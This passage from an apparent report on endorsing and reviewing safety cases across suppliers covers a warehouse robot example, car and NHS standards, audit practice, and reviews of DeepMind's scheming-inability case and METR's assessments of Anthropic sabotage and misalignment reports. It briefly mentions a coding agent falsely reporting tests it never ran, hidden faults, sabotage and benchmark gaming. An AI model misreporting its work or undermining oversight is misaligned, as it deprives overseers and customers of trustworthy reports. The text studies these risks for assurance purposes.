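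**Failure modes.** Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, including deception, as low and similar to that of an earlier model, and referred customers to the system card for details. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. These ratings help people judge whether the developer should release the model. RobotCorp would have the same difficulty with them as it had with DeepMind's "severe harm", because one injured worker is not a catastrophe in this sense.

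The AI Act requires developers to give customers a "good understanding" of a model's capabilities and limitations. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider this requirement too vague. A developer could report that its model does well on a broad range of tasks and add some general caveats, and the customer would have few ways to demand more.

An amendment the EU adopted in June 2026 is more specific. If a customer adapts a general-purpose AI system for a use that the Act classes as high-risk, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give targeted access for testing. This is close to what Barrett and colleagues want. But the provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in this way, so it could avoid the duty by ruling out the uses for which customers most need the information.

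**Evaluation results.** Developers come closest to the list here, because system cards report results for named versions. But some conclusions still rest on comparisons between versions. Anthropic told customers that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because they are the same underlying model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic noted that it had rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, that Opus 5 was not more capable overall, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. Google went further in its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, assuming that if a model does not reach the alert threshold for a critical capability level, models developed before the next regular test will not reach that level either.

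Comparisons like these are reasonable when the models are similar, but a customer needs to know which results were measured and which were inferred. The customer must also account for its own changes. An agent with permission to alter a robot's software is a different configuration from a model that answers test questions, even if both have the same version number.

Missing information also affects companies further along the chain. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), vendors that sell AI to governments say they often cannot answer questions about a model's training data or inner workings because the upstream developer has not told them. Under the AI Act, companies are expected to fill such gaps through written agreements, and the Act encourages the EU's AI Office to recommend voluntary terms for them. Punzi and colleagues report that the Office had not published any by November 2026. Without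 recommended terms, companies have to negotiate their own, and a small robot maker has little power to do so.

Customers can download and examine an open model, but they may get no better documentation. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) covers models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and finds that entries on limitations, safety risks and intended use are often incomplete and that some descriptions are just placeholders. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that practices that make models easier to publish are associated with more work for users, who have to inspect files, run their own tests and ask for help on forums.

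### Are there too many uses to foresee?

A developer could reply that it cannot write conditions for uses it has never imagined. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only when a customer combines a model with particular tools in a particular place. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better than the original in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

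The components around the model can also cause failures. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's messages about deadlines, another classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, and the system files a formal report about a moment of stress. Testing the language model alone would not reveal this failure.

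Makers of real-time operating systems and car chips face a milder form of the same problem. They support a few claims that many customers will need, rather than trying to list every use. A model developer could likewise make claims about only a few common uses, such as writing code.

The comparison has limits. Engineers can test an operating system against an exact specification, such as starting each program before its deadline, but nobody can write an equally exact one for "help our engineers with the robot's software". A model may also do well at one task and badly at another that looks similar. These are good reasons not to endorse a model as safe for every use, but a developer can still state which tasks it tested, with which tools, and where the model failed. The vending machine's second owner would have benefited from knowing that the good results came from one office.

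### Do claims about capabilities date too quickly?

DeepMind's case relied on a model lacking abilities that developers are trying to improve. A model that understands its situation better is a more useful assistant, but harder to cover with an inability argument. Risk ratings can also change for other reasons. In its card for Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, Anthropic cited the "very low" alignment risk of Fable 5. In the later card for Fable 5.1, it rated the risk "low rather than very low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A customer who had relied on the July comparison would want to know whether the new rating also applied to Opus 5.

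Vendors of other software handle change by tying each claim to a release, as vendor A did with release 4.2 of its vision system. RobotCorp's team did the same for its agent and also put a time limit on the claim. Model developers would have to update their claims more often, and the work is considerable. The outside team spent about four person-months on one round of reviewing DeepMind's case.

Some of the information lasts longer, though. If a developer finds that one version of a coding agent claims to have run tests that it has not, this remains true of that version. A claim that the version *cannot* do something is easier to overturn, because somebody may later find a prompt or add a tool that brings out the ability. The objection is therefore strong against inability claims like DeepMind's, but weak against a list of known failures and the conditions under which they occur.

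### Would disclosure help attackers?

A detailed account of how to make a coding agent hide a fault would help RobotCorp design its controls, but it would also help a saboteur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to limit what they reveal about training data, including protecting their intellectual property and the security of their models. It also notes that this secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to assess how the data affects safety.

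Vendors of ordinary components often show an assessor confidential evidence that they do not give to customers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends a similar arrangement for AI. The developer would publish the structure of its argument, with the assumptions and limitations, and state where it has withheld evidence and what role that evidence plays in the argument. Trusted reviewers could then examine the withheld evidence under controlled access. Anthropic already offers Mythos 5 only to selected partners, and a developer could restrict its most sensitive documents in the same way.

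Controlled access would not cover every customer. A model may have millions of users, and a robot maker with a dozen employees is unlikely to be among the few given access. The public statement therefore has to contain enough information for such a company to use. An engineer can learn from "The agent sometimes reports tests that it has not run", and the sentence gives an attacker little help. A developer has even less reason to keep its conditions of use secret, since customers cannot meet conditions they have not seen.

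## Who should endorse which claim?

Even if the robot's integrator has usable safety statements from both vendors, someone still has to endorse every claim in the argument, including those in neither statement. One accountable owner could endorse the whole argument. Alternatively, each organisation could endorse its own module, and the integrator could endorse the claims that connect them. A third option is for an outside certifier to endorse parts that many integrators reuse.

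### One owner endorses the whole argument

If the robot injures somebody, the cause may be a sensor, the braking software, a dim lamp or a combination of these. An owner who has endorsed the whole argument cannot avoid responsibility by blaming another company's part. The owner also has a strong reason to look for missing claims before the robot starts work, because the owner is responsible by default for any claim that nobody else has taken on. Several organisations signed or reviewed something on the Cambrian line and in the Nimrod safety case, but nobody was responsible for some important claims.

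The main objection is that no owner knows enough to check every claim. The integrator cannot reconstruct vendor A's argument about a trained model, so its signature under the miss rate adds no support for that figure. The extra signature can mislead, because readers who see two names may think two organisations have checked the claim.

Supporters of a single owner can fairly reply that people often answer for work they could not do themselves. A main contractor answers for the wiring in a new building without being an electrician, but needs a good reason to trust the electrician. The integrator likewise needs a good reason to trust vendor A. The best reason would be vendor A's own endorsement of its miss rate, with the evidence behind it, so the single owner would still need endorsements from other people.

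### Each organisation endorses its own module

A supplier knows the limits of its product and can write them into the claim it signs. Hodge and colleagues, who studied factory vehicles, propose a standard form for these claims, in which the component provides a stated property with a stated confidence if a stated condition holds. In their example, a pressure sensor measures air pressure with an accuracy of 0.1%, with 99% confidence, provided that the temperature is above −20°C. The supplier knows that the sensor performs worse in extreme cold, and the integrator can judge whether the factory ever gets that cold. *Modular Safety Cases for the Assurance of Industry 4.0* (Habli, Sljivo and colleagues, 2020) proposes a similar model for factories full of connected devices, and gives responsibilities to cloud service providers as well as suppliers and integrators.

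Under this arrangement the integrator endorses the joins, such as the claim that the two detectors seldom miss the same person.

The objection is that the robot can still be dangerous even if every party signs honestly, because some claims belong to no module. A signature on every page also makes the folder look complete, which may discourage people from asking what is missing. Vendors have an incentive to narrow their claims, which makes the problem worse. For example, a vendor can safely sign "The vision system detects people in the conditions in which we tested it", but that claim is almost useless to a buyer.

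One remedy is to make the integrator responsible for every claim that nobody else has agreed to endorse, and let it reject a claim that is too narrow. The integrator becomes a kind of owner again, but it vouches only for what it can examine. A hazard that no party has imagined would still have no endorser, though a single owner would probably have overlooked it too.

### A certifier endorses parts for reuse

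Vendor A wants to sell its vision system and the integrator wants to deliver its robot on time, so neither is eager to find a fault late in the project. A certifier has less to lose by finding one, although it is not fully independent if vendor A pays its fee.

A certifier can also spend more time on an examination than a single integrator can. If 50 integrators bought the vision system and each spent two weeks examining it, they would spend 100 weeks in total on 50 fairly shallow examinations. A certifier could spend 20 weeks on one thorough examination, and vendor A would have to show its confidential recordings to one outsider instead of 50.

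But the certifier has never seen the warehouse or its cold-store workers in padded suits. If it makes a mistake, all 50 integrators may rely on that mistake, whereas 50 separate examiners would probably not all have made it.

Outside endorsers may also promise less than buyers assume. For example, the clinical safety group at NHS Digital, an IT body in England's National Health Service, "fully endorsed" the safety approach behind a guide for connecting software that helps clinicians make decisions. NHS Digital's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report*, which reports the endorsement, also states that it transfers no risk to the group and that the manufacturer and the deploying organisation remain responsible for managing clinical risk. The group vouched for how a team had worked, but did not assess the products that manufacturers would build from the guide.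 A hospital that saw only the words "fully endorsed" could easily miss these limits.

Supporters of certification can answer that a certifier should never make claims about a particular warehouse. It can endorse the claim that the vision system misses at most 1 person in 1,000 under vendor A's conditions of use, and print those conditions on the certificate. EN 50129 treats generic rail products in much the same way. The certificate saves the integrator some work on the vision system, but someone other than the certifier has to endorse the claim that the warehouse meets the conditions.

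### How Ford divides the work with its suppliers

The car standard ISO 26262 requires a carmaker and its suppliers to define who does what for safety, which they can do in a "development interface agreement". *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management*, by Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, describes an approach tried at Ford, where Frese works. Their example is a driver assistance system with a camera, a radar, a processing unit, and controls for the brakes and engine. Several suppliers make the parts and the carmaker is responsible for the whole system, so the arrangement closely resembles the warehouse robot's.

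For each document, the agreement sets out who is responsible for it, when the parties exchange it, and whether they exchange a full or a short version. It also states whether the supplier sends the document or only shows it on its own premises, and whether the carmaker spot-checks it, does a full technical review or formally approves it. The following entries are invented examples of what an agreement between vendor A and the robot's integrator might contain.

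| Document | Responsible party | How the other party sees it | Level of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements for detecting people | Integrator | Full copy, before vendor A adapts its software | Full technical review by vendor A |
| Safety manual for release 4.2 | Vendor A | Full copy, before the integrator fixes the camera's position | Approval by the integrator |
| Recordings of the 45 people missed in tests | Vendor A | On vendor A's premises only | Spot check by the integrator |

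Frese and colleagues recommend that the agreement also list the documents the parties will not exchange. The integrator would then at least know that the recordings exist and could ask to see them.

The carmaker also appoints a team to assess each supplier's safety work and recommend accepting it, accepting it with conditions or rejecting it. Frese and colleagues advise the team to concentrate on engineering documents rather than only on presentations and descriptions of procedures. The team can compare each safety requirement the carmaker sent with the supplier's version of it, then spot-check the more detailed requirements under it. This comparison could reveal, for example, that a supplier had treated a limit of 0.2 seconds as an average.

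However, the agreement allocates documents, each of which can contain many claims. An integrator that "approves" vendor A's safety analysis may be endorsing it or only accepting it. Separate agreements with each supplier can also leave out anything that concerns two suppliers. Vendor A's agreement covers the camera and vendor B's covers the lidar, so the integrator has to remember to have someone show how often both sensors miss the same person.

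Frese and colleagues report that pilot projects in driver assistance and chassis electronics used their process successfully. They give no figures on faults found or time saved, so the pilots show that the process is workable but not how much safer it made the cars.

### Two safety cases in the English health service

England's National Health Service (NHS) divides endorsement between the company that makes a digital tool and the organisation that uses it. Under the standard DCB0129, the manufacturer writes a clinical safety case for its product, and under DCB0160, each hospital or other care organisation writes another for its own use of that product. Each side has a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety.

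Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, explain that a manufacturer can use the same safety case for every customer, but each customer has to make its own assessment. Two hospitals that buy the same prescribing software may have different wards, staff and backup arrangements, so neither can use the other's assessment.

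The manufacturer must share its safety case report with the deploying organisation, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. ISO 14971, a risk management standard for medical devices, requires the manufacturer to disclose only the remaining risks, in the instructions, manual or labelling, and lets it keep its other safety documents private.

This division is sensible in principle, but Oskrochi and colleagues found that most organisations were not following it. In early 2025 they sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. The 178 that reported how many digital tools they used had 14,747 deployments in total, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. In the median organisation, only 25.6% of deployments had both safety cases. Across all deployments with data on this point, 17.3% had both and 70.1% had no documented assurance.

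A tool without a safety case may still be safe. Some organisations may also have had documents that they failed to find, but the figures are so low that poor filing is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Oskrochi and colleagues point out that no central body monitors compliance. A rule about who should sign has little effect if nobody is responsible for checking for missing signatures.

The 2018 versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 remain in force. NHS England's catalogue entry for DCB0160, *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), lists it as active and gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date of a consultation on revising both standards. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. This is a weaker duty than the legal requirement to comply that Oskrochi and colleagues describe.

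The underlying law now allows a stronger duty. Since July 2025 it has provided for standards with which organisations "must comply", and since February 2026 this duty can extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers. In 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and other experts. All of them wanted to keep mandatory requirements. They considered the current means of enforcement insufficient and found gaps in how the standards deal with AI, complex interactions between systems, and collaboration across organisations.

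### Four parties in one shared argument

In a Japanese experiment with a less formal arrangement, four parties wrote in the same safety argument and could all challenge one another. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (Kuramitsu, 2015) describes the experiment, which concerned ASPEN, a website where university students wrote, ran and submitted programs. Kuramitsu was the owner, one firm developed the software, another operated the service, and an instructor from a different institution represented the users.

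No regulator was going to assess ASPEN, so Kuramitsu relied on the parties' conflicting interests. A developer may want to save money on testing, for example, while an operator has to deal with whatever goes wrong later. An online tool recorded who wrote each element of the argument. Anybody could attach a rebuttal, which is a defeater attributed to a named person. If nobody challenged a claim, the project treated it as approved by all the parties, who then shared some responsibility for it.

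The participants had never used assurance cases, but they could take part after a lecture of about an hour on Goal Structuring Notation. Kuramitsu called rebuttals "risks" so that people would feel more comfortable raising them. During the two-year project the parties revised the argument 40 times, and it grew from 4 elements to 134.

The operator made nine rebuttals to the developer's claims before the service opened. One was to the claim that students' programs would never disappear. The developer's evidence was that the system stored them in a version-control repository, which keeps a history of changes. The operator pointed out that the disk could fail. It was too late to redesign the storage, so the operator agreed to make regular backups. The claim then depended on the operator's work as well as the developer's.

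Other disputes were harder to settle. The operator often asked for more evidence than the developer could realistically provide, and Kuramitsu had to mediate. Kuramitsu doubts the two would have agreed without a coordinator.

The operator's own claims received much less scrutiny. Review led to 10 revisions of the developer's claims but only 2 of the operator's. The operator, an engineer with more than ten years' experience, claimed that the servers could "scale out", meaning the service could add capacity as demand grew. Nobody objected, although the operator had not tested this with real traffic.

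The servers then went down in the middle of a class. The operator suspected the software, but the bugs the developer found were not the cause. Three weeks later the operator discovered that traffic had risen too quickly for the servers to scale. It asked the instructor to keep the students from all using the site at the same time. The instructor insisted on the extra servers the operator had claimed it could provide, and the service recovered once it had more capacity.

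The owner had also made a mistake at the top of the argument, by assuming that 100 students would work from home, with at most 5 using the site at once. A class of 40 was smaller than the expected total but could put eight times the expected load on the servers. Nobody had challenged this assumption, so under the project's rules all four parties had approved it.

The names in the argument helped after the failure, because the instructor could point to a specific promise by the operator, but they did not lead anybody to test that promise beforehand. Treating silence as approval was probably a mistake, since an instructor who says nothing about servers may have no opinion on them. The warehouse robot's parties should have to sign each claim they endorse and list the evidence they have seen. ASPEN was a single project, run and studied by the same person, and Kuramitsu acknowledges it is hard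 to tell how much the method improved the service.

### An endorsement table for the warehouse robot

In the invented table below, each vendor endorses claims about its own product, the operator endorses claims about the site, and the integrator endorses the rest. The evidence column lists only what the endorser has examined. Whoever needs to rely on a claim has to accept it. A real table would name a person for each organisation, as the health service does with its clinical safety officers.

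| Claim | Endorser | Conditions | Evidence seen by the endorser | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The vision system misses at most 1 person in 1,000 within 6 metres | Vendor A | Release 4.2; at least 200 lux; camera height and view as specified; clean lens; outline of head and shoulders visible | 45 misses in 60,000 recorded encounters | Integrator |
| 2. The lidar detector misses at most 1 person in 1,000 within 6 metres | Vendor B | Clean air and a clean lens | Trials on a test track | Integrator |
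| 3. The robot begins to brake within 0.2 seconds if the lidar picture freezes | Integrator, because vendor B declined | The monitoring software is running | Tests in which engineers froze the picture | Operator |
| 4. The robot stops within 2 metres once either sensor reports a person | Integrator | Dry floor; load under 500 kg; speed up to 1.5 metres per second | Braking trials | Operator |
| 5. The lidar misses at most 1% of the people whom the vision system misses | Integrator | Main aisles; the tested release of each detector | 300 staged scenes that had defeated the vision system, with no misses by the lidar | Operator |
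| 6. The warehouse meets every condition in claims 1 to 5 that depends on the site | Operator | Current layout, staff and shifts | Light readings; cleaning and loading records; observation of every shift | Integrator |
| 7. The parties have searched for hazards together, and the integrator has dealt with every hazard on the list | Integrator | Current site, tasks and product releases | Records of the joint search; each party's signed statement that the list includes every hazard it knows of | Operator |
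| 8. The risk of injury to pedestrians stays below the agreed limit | Integrator | Claims 1 to 7 remain true | The complete argument and the evidence for the integrator's own claims | Operator's site director |

**Independence of the detectors.** Claim 5 could easily be left without an endorser because neither vendor can support it alone, but without it the integrator cannot promise at most 1 double miss in 100,000 encounters. The RobotCorp exercise by Barrett and colleagues had a similar problem. Its argument that several protective measures were jointly sufficient depended on them having no shared way of failing, and the team recorded this as an open defeater of high severity.

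**Conditions of use.** Vendor A may think its job is done once it has written the conditions down, while the operator may never have read them. The operator should therefore sign for each condition in claim 6 separately and record how it checked. It is easy to confirm that the floor receives 240 lux, but somebody has to watch who uses the aisle to confirm that clothing leaves the outline of the head and shoulders visible. If cold-store workers still cross the aisle in their padded suits, the operator should leave the clothing condition unsigned, and the integrator cannot use claim 1 there.

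**Completeness of the hazard list.** Nobody can honestly endorse the claim that a list contains every hazard. RobotCorp's safety case claimed that the team had identified all the remaining risks. One defeater was that employees might change their behaviour unforeseeably as they got used to the coding agent, and the team concluded that better evidence or arguments could not solve this. The more modest Claim 7 commits the parties to a search they can describe and to disclosing the hazards they already know. A vendor that had seen its detector freeze at another site could not truthfully sign Claim 7 without disclosing it.

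In the table, the integrator endorses claim 8, the overall claim, and the operator's site director accepts it before authorising the robot to run. The operator could endorse claim 8 instead, since it controls how people use the robot, but it has not seen most of the technical evidence and already contributes what it knows through claim 6.

### What is a signature worth when the signer relies on others?

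The integrator's chief engineer, who signs claim 8, can explain the braking trials and the tests on the two detectors. The engineer has to rely on other people to explain the vision system, the lidar and conditions in the warehouse.

Even well-founded trust can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose that each of the seven supporting claims has a 95% chance of being true and that errors in them are independent. The chance that all seven are true is:

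0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

If the errors are related, the chance that every contributor is right could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. One false claim would not necessarily make the robot dangerous, because the design has some margin. Still, an engineer who is 95% sure of each contributor should not be 95% sure of the whole argument.

The engineer should mark each part of the argument to show readers whether the engineer can defend the reasoning or is trusting it on good grounds. Barrett and colleagues call the first "direct grasp" and the second "warranted deference".

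For vendor A's miss rate, a good warrant might be that the engineer has watched the 45 recordings and repeated part of the analysis. Deference also requires someone to defer to. RobotCorp's team proposed one control with no standard precedent, so it could not base performance targets on earlier practice. The team noted that warranted deference could not fill this gap, for the same reason.

Barrett and colleagues propose that a decision-maker record all this in a Personal Understanding Statement. The statement is a small assurance case whose top claim is that the signer understands enough to make a particular decision from the analysis provided. Four supporting claims cover the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision rather than another. The last claim matters because a signer can fully understand the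 other three subjects and still be considering the wrong decision.

The signer has to show five abilities for each of these subjects. For the safety argument, the robot's chief engineer might have to do the following:

| Ability | Possible task for the chief engineer |
|---|---|
| Reason | Show why 300 staged scenes support a limit of 1 double miss in 100,000 |
| Explain | Describe the argument to a warehouse worker, who then repeats it correctly |
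| Predict | Say which claims fail if the operator turns off half the lamps |
| Challenge | Find errors that an expert has hidden in a plausible analysis |
| Revise | Say how the argument must change if the lidar misses 5% of the people whom the vision system misses |

Barrett and colleagues suggest demanding versions of such tasks. In one, an expert secretly prepares six changes to the system, and the signer must predict the effects of at least five, either correctly or with good reasons. In another, the signer explains the system and takes questions for 15 minutes without falling back on "the case says so".

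The statement also lists what the signer does not understand. For each gap, the signer records how much they understand and whether the decision depends on it. One member of the RobotCorp team understood only the role of Gemini 2.5's internal architecture, but judged that the decision did not depend on the details. The team called this kind of gap "felicitous ignorance". Another member had no idea where the target of a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm came from, and the decision did depend on that. When the decision depends on a gap, the signer must learn the answer, defer to somebody and state why, or decline to decide. The team had not derived the target from anything, so nobody could have given a good reason for deferring.

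Writing these statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the analysis themselves. This is encouraging but limited evidence. The team devised the tests but never took them, so nobody knows how long they would take, how many capable engineers would fail, or whether people who pass make better decisions. Each of the four members covered only one of the four subjects, whereas a real signer would have to cover them all. The team had not yet written the claim that the signer would make about the decision and its consequences.

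Barrett and colleagues also leave open how deference should work in a large company. A chief executive may defer to the chief technology officer, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. The document might then carry four signatures although only the engineers had examined the evidence. Under one of the proposed tests, signers must say what would change if the people they trusted turned out not to understand a risk either. A chief executive who cannot answer has little basis for endorsing the argument, however many others have signed.

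## Who should review the parts, and who should review the whole?

An executive who defers to the safety engineers needs someone else to have checked their work for mistakes. For the warehouse robot, four kinds of reviewer could do this: the author's colleagues, the integrator, an independent assessor and a regulator. Each sees different documents, so one may easily spot a mistake that another would miss.

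*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement in safety-critical industries, citing Kelly. The developer writes and reviews the safety case, and a certification authority then accepts it if it has no major flaw in the reasoning or weakness in the evidence. When several organisations write the argument, somebody also has to check each vendor's module on the buyer's behalf and check the connections between modules. A sensible division for the robot might look like this.

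| Reviewer | What the reviewer can see | What the reviewer may miss | Role in the argument contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A's own staff | Everything about the vision system, including its training data | Conditions in the warehouse; assumptions that everybody at vendor A shares | Read the contracts that cite vendor A's claims |
| Integrator | The whole robot, and whatever the vendors agree to show | Faults inside the trained model | Writes most of the contracts |
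| Independent assessor | The whole argument, and confidential evidence on agreed terms | Anything outside the terms of the appointment | Examines every contract |
| Regulator | The finished case and the assessor's report | Problems that neither document mentions | Samples the contracts behind the worst hazards |

The integrator needs to check whether vendor A's statement applies to this robot, and should not spend time repeating vendor A's tests. For example, it needs to check that the camera sits between 0.8 and 1.2 metres above the floor, as the conditions of use require.

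The contracts need an outside reviewer because the integrator writes most of them. Suppose the integrator mounts the camera at 1.5 metres and cites vendor A's miss rate anyway. The integrator's own reviewers may overlook the error too, but vendor A's engineers would probably notice it at once. The integrator should therefore send them every contract that uses their claims. Vendor A cannot judge the contract stating that the lidar misses at most 1% of the people whom the vision system misses, because it has no access to vendor B's evidence. Only an assessor appointed to examine the whole argument can check that contract independently.

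Such an assessor may face a safety case that, for an air traffic control system, can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to Yu and colleagues. Reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers do, and if they have to search the paperwork for the argument, they may comment on its presentation instead of its substance. Kelly's review method has four stages: understand the argument, check the notation, check that the argument contains enough detail to judge, and try to defeat it. An assessor who runs out of time after the second stage will have checked the diagram without testing the argument it shows.

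If no regulator has to accept the robot, the operator's site director is the last person who can refuse it. The assessor should therefore send the report straight to the site director, including any findings that the integrator disputes.

### When may one assessor rely on another?

Suppose vendor A has already paid a testing firm to assess its vision system. The robot's assessor could reasonably rely on that work under five conditions:

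1. The firm examined the release and configuration that the robot uses.
2. It examined the same claim, against a limit at least as strict.
3. The conditions it assumed hold in this warehouse, or a contract deals with the difference.
4. It was competent to do the work and had no stake in the result.
5. Its report states what it examined, how thoroughly, and what it left unresolved.

The assessor on the Cambrian line relied on a French railway's review of a different document, which fails the second condition.

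Relying on another assessor's report saves work, but it means the module is examined only once. Suppose each assessor would find 70% of the serious faults in vendor A's module. If both examine it and they miss faults independently, 9% of the faults (0.3 × 0.3) will be missed. If the robot's assessor accepts the firm's report instead, 30% will be missed. Two assessors with similar training would probably miss some of the same faults, so the real benefit of a second examination is smaller than this.

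The robot's assessor could also repeat part of the work. If vendor A had wrongly recorded 1% of its 60,000 encounters as successful detections, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the errors. But even 60 hidden misses would raise the total from 45 to 105, or 1.75 per 1,000, which is well over vendor A's limit. The assessor would have to check about 3,000 recordings to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 60.

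### How do financial auditors divide the work?

Financial auditors have explicit rules for this problem, because different firms often audit different subsidiaries of one company. Under the international standard ISA 600 (Revised), the group auditor directs and reviews the work of the other firms and remains fully responsible for the opinion on the group's accounts. The group auditor may refer to the other firms in the report only if the law requires it, and must then add that the reference does not reduce the group auditor's responsibility.

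In the United States, the lead auditor may instead divide responsibility with another firm under AS 1206, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. The lead auditor's report must then make the division clear and state how much the other firm audited, for example as a percentage of total assets or revenue.

Both standards still require work on the consolidation, the step that combines the subsidiaries' accounts. If one subsidiary sells goods to another, the group has to remove the sale from its own revenue, so the group's total can be wrong even when each subsidiary's accounts are correct. The equivalent mistake for the robot would be to multiply two correct miss rates without checking that the misses are independent.

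| Practice in group audits | Equivalent for the robot | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| The lead auditor covers the consolidation | The assessor of the whole examines the argument contracts | Yes |
| The lead auditor considers the other firm's competence and independence | The assessor checks who examined the vision system and who paid | Yes |
| Each subsidiary gets a lower limit for errors than the whole group | Each component gets a share of the acceptable risk | Partly, because sums of money add up but failures can share a cause |
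| An American report can give the other firm's share of assets | The assessor's report names the parts that somebody else assessed | The names do, but a percentage would mean little |
| Auditors apply common accounting and auditing standards | Assessors apply common safety standards | Better for rail equipment than for AI models |

An American-style report on the robot might read: "We assessed the robot and every argument contract. Another firm assessed release 4.2 of the vision system, and we have not repeated its work." This is honest, and the operator can see where to ask for more. To give an undivided opinion in the international style, the assessor would have to examine the other firm's work closely enough to take responsibility for it, which would probably require access to vendor A's confidential recordings. In either style, the assessor has to take full responsibility for the contracts,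 because the other firm never saw them.

The lack of common standards is the most serious limit on the comparison for frontier AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that could be verified, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, whereas an auditor checking a bank balance knows what to measure. Good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training has taught the model to game them.

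### What can outsiders find in a published case?

The external review of Google DeepMind's scheming case shows how much a team can do with a public document and almost no access. Six reviewers, some of whom had never worked on a safety case, each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

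According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, each member of the review team first read the case alone and listed concerns, to avoid group-think. The team then examined the scope of the case, identified four ways the model could cause severe harm, and searched every step of the argument for defeaters. Two members took one branch each and then criticised each other's findings. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases" to argue that the safety case did not justify deployment. In them, the team criticised DeepMind's use of test results, its reliance on human oversight, and the lack of any argument about the company's own processes.

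The reviewers spent part of their time reconstructing information that DeepMind might already have had. The published case did not include a description of the complete system and its surroundings, a hazard analysis, or the safety requirements that would follow from one. It also did not explain how rigorous the argument needed to be. The reviewers estimated this themselves from the severity of the possible harm, the number of situations in which it could arise and how easily people could stop it. They concluded that the case needed a high level of rigour and did not reach it.

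The reviewers questioned the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind described its support for this premise as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short passage arguing that oversight of employees had been sufficient in the past, with no formal threat model or worked examples. Their counterexamples included a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. That loss is less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it is a weaker counterexample than the CrowdStrike failure.

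The review team recommends that developers state which decision a case supports, define the harm it covers, and give reviewers the hazard analysis and a model of the system. Reviewers should assess the main risks themselves before reading the developer's assessment, so that it does not influence them. The team also tried formally rating how strongly each piece of evidence supported each claim. This made members look at the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the ratings directly useful.

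With closer contact, the reviewers could have returned the case early and asked for the missing documents. They completed only one round, so their report contains no sustained reply from DeepMind, which may have had good answers to some of the criticisms.

### What has METR endorsed?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments with much more access. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts with and without redactions. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic also shared an unredacted report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but could have used more analysis in places.

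METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from these models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR still accepted the claim because of other evidence, and expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report.

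A reviewer can therefore agree with a claim while rejecting the argument for it. That agreement may be enough for Anthropic's own decision, because the company also has the other evidence. But a customer who wants to build the argument into its own safety case has only the part that METR found inadequate.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would act against their developer's or users' intentions in high-stakes settings. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. The commentator thezvi, in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

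METR's latest reviews, both dated 5 November 2026, draw on far more evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also judged that the public report "overall understates" how much AI development was accelerating. Someone told only that METR agreed about the risk would miss both criticisms.

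### Who could edit the reviews?

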